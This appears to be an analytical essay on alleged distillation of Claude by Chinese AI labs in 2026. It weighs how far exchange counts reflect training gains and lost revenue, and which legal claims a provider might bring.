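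In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) doubts that distillation matters as much as its critics say, because DeepSeek made some of China's strongest models despite sending the fewest exchanges in the February ranking. He wrote this in July, and in September Anthropic attributed 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek, sent over just two weeks. The February count also covered only Claude, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of collecting answers from OpenAI's models too. Sokhansanj's broader conclusion, that nobody knows how much distillation contributes, doesn't depend on the ranking.

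### What an exchange can contain

Suppose a developer's program asks Claude to give the reasoning behind a bug fix, then to tidy that reasoning, and then to give a score from 1 to 10. Anthropic counts three exchanges, but the developer has one training example. The score may be a single token, while the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens.

Zhipu's campaign is the clearest real case. Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges in June to clean text it had already harvested. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2 million exchanges cleaned text and the other million each produced a new reasoning trace. Zhipu would then have at most a million examples, a third of the count. The cleaning still has value because the student trains on the cleaned version, which Claude also wrote, but it is a mistake to count the original and the cleaned version as two separate gains.

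Some exchanges produce nothing useful, including most of one lab's 12,000 tests of extraction techniques. Anthropic doesn't say whether its totals include requests it blocked.

Other exchanges may have mainly served customers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek relayed some of its users' coding requests to Claude, but doesn't say what share of the 12.1 million exchanges these made up. A coding agent sends a request at every step, so a few tens of thousands of busy programmers could produce 864,000 requests a day. If so, much of the increase since February could come from DeepSeek's decision to relay requests, and the amount of text it saved for training might have grown far less than the number of exchanges.

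A small number of exchanges can also produce a large training gain. One exchange in which Claude writes a reusable task for reinforcement learning may improve a model more than a thousand routine answers would.

### Lambert's token estimate

Counting tokens instead of exchanges at least takes length into account. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, made the best-known estimate on the day of Anthropic's February announcement. He assumed each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Lambert worked on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its dataset for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had 20 billion tokens, and he considers a dataset ten times that size very reasonable.

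CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that this estimated total, even if divided among the three accused labs, would exceed the SFT dataset for DeepSeek's R1 "by orders of magnitude". It puts that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal split would give each lab 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the size of R1's dataset, or about one order of magnitude more. The labs' shares were also far from equal. By Lambert's method, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's dataset.

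Many of the tokens may also be repeats, since coding tools keep resending the conversation. Suppose a session starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, then grows by 500 tokens at each of 40 steps, 300 of them written by Claude. Counting repeats, the 40 exchanges contain 610,000 tokens, or about 15,000 each, well within Lambert's range. But the finished conversation contains only 25,000 tokens, of which Claude wrote 12,000. A developer that trains only on Claude's words, as is usual in SFT, can use only about 2% of the 610,000.

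If all of Moonshot's and MiniMax's traffic had looked like this, the 150 to 400 billion tokens would shrink to between 3 and 8 billion. That is still substantial, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. The true figure for the two labs is probably higher than this, because extraction prompts that a program sends one at a time involve much less repetition.

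Lambert's method gives implausibly high token counts for the September figures. It would put Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset. Unless Alibaba also used Claude's text in pretraining, its exchanges were probably shorter than Lambert assumed, highly repetitive or mostly discarded.

The US agencies' figures are too vague to settle the matter. The NSA, CISA and FBI put the total for all six companies they accuse at "billions of tokens", whereas Lambert's estimate for two of them is in the hundreds of billions. Help Net Security reports that the agencies also use "billions" for what Zhipu alone took from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agencies may be using "billions" loosely or counting only the text that the companies kept.

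Training on the same text repeatedly can harm a student. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) describes an experiment that trained students of three sizes on about 200,000 tokens each but varied how much of the text was distinct. When the students saw the same data about 12 times, their loss on one set of questions rose by 0.29 for the smallest and 4.85 for the largest, in natural-log units. With nine times as much distinct data and the same total, the loss fell by nearly 1 for each student. On two other sets of questions, the extra variety reduced the harm but didn't produce a gain. These datasets are tiny compared with any of the campaigns, so the numbers don't carry over, but the same volume of training text made a student better or worse depending on how much of it was distinct.

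Lambert himself calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, V4, and thought a small team had probably collected them without much of the company knowing. He thinks distillation can give a massive boost to a lab that has no training pipeline for a skill. He considered Anthropic's concern fair but would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning needs text generated by the model being trained.

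Lambert builds open models with synthetic data, so he has a stake in the question. He also made this assessment before Anthropic reported Alibaba's campaign, which was more than nine times the size of the three February campaigns combined. Larger campaigns weaken his point about DeepSeek's small sample, but not his point about reinforcement learning.

### From saved answers to a better model

Anthropic has some evidence about storage and training that doesn't rely on exchange counts. Zhipu must have kept Claude's reasoning, because it sent that reasoning back for cleaning. If Anthropic's account of Alibaba's pipeline is accurate, Alibaba kept some of Claude's answers and trained Qwen models on them.

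That account doesn't show how many of the 151 million exchanges Alibaba used, or in which model. Anthropic counted exchanges made between May and July, so they can't have contributed to any version of Qwen that Alibaba finished before May. Alibaba could have trained such a version only on earlier exchanges, for which Anthropic has published no count.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and official documents. The records show researchers using American models to write answers and code for training, and companies developing software to automate the work. This is strong evidence that the practice is common, because much of it comes from the people doing it. But many of the records concern smaller models for particular industries, and Reuters doesn't connect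 them to the traffic that Anthropic counted.

It is harder to show that a model improved because of the training. A White House memo in April said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance and only appear comparable "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true and cites the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. But even a real improvement from one Qwen or GLM model to the next could come from a better design, more computation or other data.

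CNAS acknowledges the same difficulty with comparisons between countries. The gap between Chinese and American models is smaller on coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles. This could be because distillation transfers coding skills more easily, or because Chinese developers spend their limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

Two small experiments show that the apparent gain from training depends on the comparison. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a student model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test before any distillation. It scored 67.8% after training on another model's worked solutions, and 31.4% after training on the answers without the reasoning. The worked solutions therefore did not improve its score on this test, and the answers alone lowered it by 37 points. Without the baseline score, the 36.4-point gap between the two trained versions could be mistaken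 for a gain from the reasoning.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on reasoning from commercial models. Gemini's reasoning raised the model's score on a competition mathematics test from 1.01% to 12.09%, a gain of 11 points. Training on ordinary questions and answers, a cheaper alternative, raised it to 11.25%, so the advantage of using Gemini's reasoning was less than one point. On school mathematics, the model scored 51.75% with Gemini's reasoning and 3.43% with the alternative, a difference of 48 points.

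### The case for a large gain

Anthropic's best argument is that it found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested. If that is right, a developer could have discarded most of what it collected and still gained a lot. Objections about repeats, failures and cleaning would then matter much less.

We can infer little from this finding about Xiaomi, because the campaigns ranged from 400,000 exchanges to 151 million, and "fewer" than Alibaba could still mean 100 million. If a small number of exchanges does bring most of the benefit, the total is also a poor measure of the training gain. Alibaba's campaign was more than six times the size of Moonshot's, but its gain could have been about the same.

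The US agencies make the boldest claim, that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the critical core of the Chinese companies' development rather than a supplement. This infers the last claim in the table directly from the first. The agencies also say that distillation greatly shortens the companies' development times and reduces their costs, but they publish no estimate of either. They may have intelligence that supports this, but readers have only the size of the campaigns to go on, and a company can collect enormous amounts of data for a project that turns out to be marginal.

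CNAS has a better argument from behaviour. It points out that the accused companies are technically skilled and compete fiercely, so distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it brought them no benefit. Their persistence after repeated bans suggests that their engineers expected one. How large a benefit this implies depends on what they paid. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $11 million at 7.5 cents each, the hypothetical list price used earlier, or about $1.6 million at the usual reseller's discount of 86%. A developer of frontier models might well spend that on a modest improvement or a gamble.

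CNAS adds that China's industry for expert-written data and reinforcement learning environments is less developed, so Chinese developers may rely on American models instead. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, attributes the same choice to price. American labs pay companies such as Scale AI and Surge for experts' written solutions, while Chinese labs get similar material from American models because it is much cheaper. On this view, China has plenty of experts who could do the work, and cutting off the American models would raise costs without stopping progress.

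The post also argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts produces the big improvements. When DeepSeek developed R1, it also trained a version with no starting examples from another model, and that version still learned to reason. The author concedes that this approach was less efficient and produced a slightly odd model. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so the author has some interest in playing down the benefit.

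The two positions are partly compatible, because a model may be able to learn a skill without Claude but learn it months sooner with Claude's help. The DeepSeek experiment is good evidence that distillation isn't necessary for reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much time or computation distillation saves. The sceptical argument is mainly about imitating answers, but Alibaba and Zhipu allegedly also used Claude to build tasks and grade work for reinforcement learning.

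Epoch AI's estimate lies between these positions. From several examples, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation. That saving would be very large, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computation. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. None of the examples measures a gain from harvested Claude conversations.

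### What happens when a developer stops

If distillation matters a great deal, a company that gives it up should fall behind, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be an example. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Hindustan Times, he told staff in July that distillation could help ByteDance keep closing the gap with the leading models but could hardly help it overtake them, and he acknowledged that giving it up was causing the company to fall behind.

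This is unusually good evidence, since Zhang could see ByteDance's internal results and had little reason to exaggerate a drawback of his own policy. But his remarks became public only as a paraphrase in the Chinese outlet LatePost, without figures. ByteDance also differs from its rivals in staff, computing power and priorities, so a researcher estimating the ban's effect could compare its progress before and after the ban with that of similar companies over the same months. If ByteDance had been gaining two points a month on some test and slowed to one, while its rivals stayed at two, the ban would be a plausible cause.

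If Anthropic's new defences really cut harvesting by 90 to 99%, Chinese models that depended on it should start to improve more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a widening gap could be a sign of that slowdown.

By early December it was too soon to see much effect from the defences, because developers can keep using conversations they saved earlier. On November 16, about five weeks after Anthropic announced its estimate, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell how much of the gap comes from losing Claude's answers and how much from losing computing power.

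The most specific estimate of the overall effect so far comes from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. Hindustan Times reports that researchers put Chinese AI three to six months behind the best American models, and that Khan thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. That would mean distillation narrows the gap by roughly three to six months. The article doesn't explain how Khan reached his estimate, and Lambert doubts that the effect would be easy to measure in months.

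### The experiment that would settle it

The direct test compares two copies of a model, one trained with the harvested conversations and one without:

$$G = S(M, X + H, C) - S(M, X + A, C)$$

*M* is the starting model, *X* is the developer's other training data and *H* is the harvested conversations. *A* is whatever the developer would have used instead, *C* is the amount of computation, and *S* is the model's score on tasks it has not seen. The difference, *G*, is the training gain.

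The choice of *A* matters most. If the second copy gets nothing in place of the conversations, the experiment tests whether the conversations are better than no extra data, which is a low bar. A realistic alternative might be answers from an open model, solutions written by paid experts or more reinforcement learning.

Both copies need the same amount of training computation, because a model may improve simply from training for longer. But the developer would also need computation to produce the alternative data, whereas Anthropic's computers produce the harvested answers. The researchers should therefore make two comparisons. The first, with equal computation for training, would test whether Claude's conversations are better teaching material. To measure how much the developer benefits from harvesting, the second should equalise the developer's total computation, including any used to produce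 the data. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, which suggests that the benefit could be much larger in the second comparison.

A third copy could train on the same requests with answers from an open model. Suppose the copy without harvested material scores 70%, the copy with Claude's answers 74% and the copy with the open model's answers 73%. Three of the four points would come from good requests, and only one from Claude's answers. A fourth copy, trained on a tenth of the conversations, would show whether volume matters. If it also scored 74%, a campaign of 15 million exchanges could have improved the model as much as one of 150 million.

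The researchers would have to put every copy through reinforcement learning before the final tests, since this can shrink or reverse differences that appear after SFT. They would also need enough test questions, because two models with the same true success rate of about 75% could score five points apart by chance on a 500-task test. Comparing the models task by task and repeating the training several times would reduce that uncertainty. The tests should include skills that the conversations didn't cover, to check whether any improvement extends beyond the targeted skill.

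CNAS proposes the same basic comparison but believes outside analysts cannot make it, because they have neither the Chinese developer's starting model nor its private data, and the harvested answers are spread across several American companies. CNAS also expects the necessary training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any particular campaign is hard to measure from outside.

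The experiment would cost much less if the researchers started from a finished pretrained model and repeated only the later stages. This would miss any effect of Claude's text on pretraining, but most of the uses Anthropic describes are in the later stages. Alibaba could run the experiment almost exactly, because it has the starting models, the other data and whatever it saved from Claude. But it has little reason to publish evidence of a large gain, and if it reported a small one, outsiders would have little reason to believe it.

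Anthropic could run a rougher version. It presumably still has many of the exchanges it counted, and Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models. Anthropic could train one of these models on a random sample of the traffic it attributes to Alibaba, after removing personal data, and compare that model with a copy trained on answers from an open model. Anthropic would have to guess at Alibaba's other training data, but outsiders would still learn far more about the training gain from this comparison than from another count.

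Sokhansanj suggests the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities, and the center could include this comparison. The center doesn't sell a rival model, but it is part of a government that has already accused the companies.

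## Whether exchange counts show lost sales

Two distillation campaigns with the same number of exchanges can have opposite effects on a provider's finances. The provider can lose money on one even if the student model learns nothing, for example when the operator pays with stolen cards. It can make money on the other even if the campaign greatly improves a rival's model, at least until the rival starts winning the provider's customers.

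### Four kinds of loss

| Loss | Example | Data needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid use | An operator pays with a stolen card and the bank reverses the charge | Payments, reversed charges and free credit on each account; the cost of answering the requests |
| Sales undercut by resellers | A company in Berlin buys Claude cheaply through a proxy | Where the proxy's customers are; how much they would have bought at the official price |
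| Customers won by an improved rival | The company moves to a Chinese model that learned from Claude | Which customers left and why; whether they would have left for the same model trained without Claude's answers |
| A shorter lead | A new Claude model has no close rival for four months instead of six | What the provider earns from being ahead; how much sooner the rival caught up because of distillation |

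Anthropic could work out most of the first loss from its own records, but the list price would be the wrong measure. If Anthropic has spare computing capacity, it loses only the cost of running the model for an unpaid request. If its servers are full, the request may delay a paying customer or force Anthropic to rent more capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses more expensive short-term capacity when it needs more than it arranged in advance.

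To measure its lost sales, Anthropic has to know what people would have done without the reseller. It does not offer commercial access in China, so a programmer in Shanghai who uses a proxy is not a lost customer. Proxy users in supported countries may not be lost customers either, because many people who buy at a discount of 86% would buy much less at full price. Suppose 100 people in Berlin each use a proxy for Claude traffic that would cost $1,000 at list price, and that 20 of them would open official accounts and spend $500 each if the proxy closed. Anthropic's lost sales are then $10,000, although the traffic had a list price of $100,000.

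### One million exchanges, five results

The effect of a set of exchanges on the provider's revenue is

$$\Delta R = P - D$$

where *P* is what the provider receives for them and keeps, and *D* is the revenue it would otherwise have earned from these users or from customers who later leave. The table applies this to a million exchanges at the earlier hypothetical list price of 7.5 cents each, or $75,000 in total. All the cases are invented.

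| What happens | *P* | *D* | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer in Beijing pays the list price through false accounts | $75,000 | $0 | +$75,000 |
| The same developer uses stolen cards, and the banks reverse every charge | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A proxy uses flat-rate subscriptions; its customers would have bought a tenth of the use at list price | $7,500 | $7,500 | $0 |
| A proxy uses free credit; its customers would have bought 40% of the use at list price | $0 | $30,000 | −$30,000 |
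| The developer in Beijing pays the list price, and its improved model later wins a customer worth $200,000 | $75,000 | $200,000 | −$125,000 |

Profit can also fall while revenue stays the same. If each answer costs the provider 3 cents to produce, the stolen cards reduce its profit by $30,000 without changing its revenue.

The first and last cases look identical on the provider's servers. The difference shows up months later in one customer's accounts, and the provider would still have to find out why that customer left.

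### What rule-breakers paid Anthropic

Anthropic has earned a lot of money from some of the traffic it objects to. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it must file before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. Anthropic disclosed in an amended version a week later that customers it had found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its total revenue for that period was $33.242 billion. The Russian business daily Vedomosti calculated the share as $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion in *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026).

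These are payments Anthropic received, so they can't measure sales it lost to the same customers. They don't measure distillation either, because the violations include unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries such as Russia, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*. The total could include a Russian student who paid for a subscription through a VPN.

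The campaigns that Anthropic has described probably account for very little of what the rule-breakers paid. At 7.5 cents each, the roughly 190 million exchanges in its September counts would cost about $14 million, which is less than 1% of what the rule-breakers paid and 0.04% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue. Longer exchanges would cost more, and Anthropic counted each developer's traffic for only part of the year, but even ten times that amount would be about 0.4% of revenue. If distillation has seriously harmed Anthropic's business, nearly all the harm must have come from what rivals did with the answers.

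The Tribune reports that Anthropic said in October it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic through its measures against distillation. Clubic describes this as paying traffic. Enforcement therefore reduced Anthropic's sales, at least at first, whereas sales would have risen if each blocked exchange had become an official purchase.

Anthropic gave no amount for the revenue. At the hypothetical token prices used earlier, a trillion tokens would cost between $5 million and $25 million. Five trillion would cost at most $125 million, or 0.7% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion.

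Further enforcement could cost Anthropic much more if it reached most of the customers behind the 5% to 7% of revenue. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement might affect its growth but didn't predict how much of this revenue it would lose. Some of these customers might open permitted accounts, and others would move to a competitor.

### Evidence from the market

Just Security argues more broadly that extraction harms American developers commercially. They spend billions on training and try to earn the money back through subscriptions and API fees, which becomes harder if a Chinese developer releases the extracted abilities in a model that anyone can download. The argument is plausible, but testing it requires evidence of why customers choose the Chinese model.

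Open models gained users in 2026. They processed more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent there. A smaller share of traffic also doesn't necessarily mean fewer sales. If total traffic on the platform had doubled from 100 units to 200 over those months (an invented figure), closed models' traffic would have grown from 87 units to just under 100, even though their share fell from 87% to less than half.

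Customers also had reasons to switch that don't depend on where a model learned its skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. A company can run an open model on its own servers if it doesn't want to send its data to anyone else, or if Anthropic doesn't sell in its country.

Prices fell across the industry as well. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September, two months after OpenAI had cut its own prices fivefold. OpenAI is not among the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, so at least some of the pressure on prices came from outside that group. EconoTimes reports that new model prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but that figure doesn't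 separate the effect of Chinese competitors from that of American ones.

Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, and mentions claims that usage drops in the summer. Anthropic also tightened its checks on users in August and September, so part of the slowdown may have come from banning paying customers, some of them distillers.

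Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that customers could spend less, choose cheaper models or adopt open-source ones, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) adds that future American rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so even a warning about distillation wouldn't be evidence that it had already reduced their sales.

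None of these figures isolates the effect of distillation. Anthropic could estimate it better by comparing how much business it loses in different kinds of work. If distillation is winning customers for its rivals, Anthropic should lose more business in the work that the campaigns targeted, such as coding, than in other work, after allowing for differences in price. This comparison would still be imperfect, because every developer is competing hard for programmers.

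### The value of being ahead

A shorter lead over rivals could cost Anthropic far more than unpaid requests. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. But that share of revenue overstates the value of a lead, because many customers move to the newest Claude whether or not a rival has caught up.

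Suppose a new model earns Anthropic an extra $300 million a month until a competitor matches it. A Chinese developer would have matched it after six months, but distillation lets the developer do so after four. Anthropic loses two months of the extra income, or $600 million, which is more than 40 times the list price of all the exchanges in its September counts.

But if OpenAI matches Anthropic's model after three months, Anthropic has already lost the extra revenue from its lead by the time the Chinese developer catches up, so distillation costs it nothing by shortening that lead. Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. A cheap open model could still take customers from all three, but that loss should be counted under customers lost to a rival, and counting it again as a shorter lead would overstate the total.

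### What a court would ask

Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that, as of February, Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the three companies it accused. Breach of contract would be the most straightforward claim, provided Anthropic could prove who accepted its terms. Damages normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. A developer that kept to Anthropic's terms would never have sent the extraction requests, so the list price of those requests is not a lost sale. Anthropic could claim unpaid bills, but to claim more it would have to prove what happened after the extraction.

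Copyright is less promising, because the answers have no human author and, as Sokhansanj points out, distillation doesn't copy the model's software. In its terms for schools, Anthropic assigns customers its rights in outputs "if any", without assuming that it has any. A programmer whose conversation a proxy sold might have a better copyright claim than Anthropic, at least over code the programmer wrote and pasted in.

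American trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sokhansanj argues that ordinary model outputs don't qualify because anyone with an account can get them.

The best reply is that a developer with thousands of false accounts can learn much more about a model than any ordinary customer. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes, even though anyone could request a quote online. The defendant had allegedly taken enough quotes to acquire a valuable part of the underlying database. Sokhansanj answers that Compulife had a proprietary database and also alleged copying of its software code, whereas a distiller receives the same kind of text as a legitimate user.

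He accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July he wrote that there was no evidence of this. Two months later Anthropic reported that Zhipu had captured Claude's reasoning traces and that Moonshot had built software to recover them. Providers encrypt their models' reasoning traces and restrict their use, which is good evidence that they take reasonable steps to keep the traces secret. Federal trade-secret law permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening an account under a false name arguably involves misrepresentation.

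The trade-secret claim over hidden reasoning is therefore considerably stronger than Sokhansanj suggests. It doesn't extend to the ordinary answers and code in a proxy's logs, and a provider would still have to show that the reasoning it lost had commercial value as a secret. Alibaba allegedly asked Claude to write its reasoning in the visible answer, which falls between hidden reasoning and ordinary output. Just Security calls it a novel question whether extracted outputs are trade secrets. One recent lawsuit made a trade-secret claim based on jailbreaking, but the parties settled before a court decided it.

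Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more promising. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act. Opening false accounts to get back in after a ban might violate it, because the user is then evading a restriction on access. Such a claim depends much more on how the developer got in than on how many answers it collected.

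A claim for lost customers would require proof of why they left. Suppose a company that spent $1 million a year on Claude moves to Kimi at half the price. Anthropic would have to show that the company would have stayed if Moonshot had trained Kimi without Claude's answers. If the company would have switched to a slightly weaker Kimi anyway to save $500,000, distillation didn't cause the loss.

In a trade-secret case, a provider can avoid some of this difficulty by claiming the rival developer's unjust gain or a reasonable royalty instead of its own lost sales. To calculate the gain, the court would need to know how much the data improved the rival's model and what that improvement was worth. An exchange count could help set a royalty, since a court might multiply a fee by the amount of secret material taken. The court would first have to exclude failures, repeats and ordinary answers, and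 then choose a fee for something Anthropic refuses to license to its competitors.
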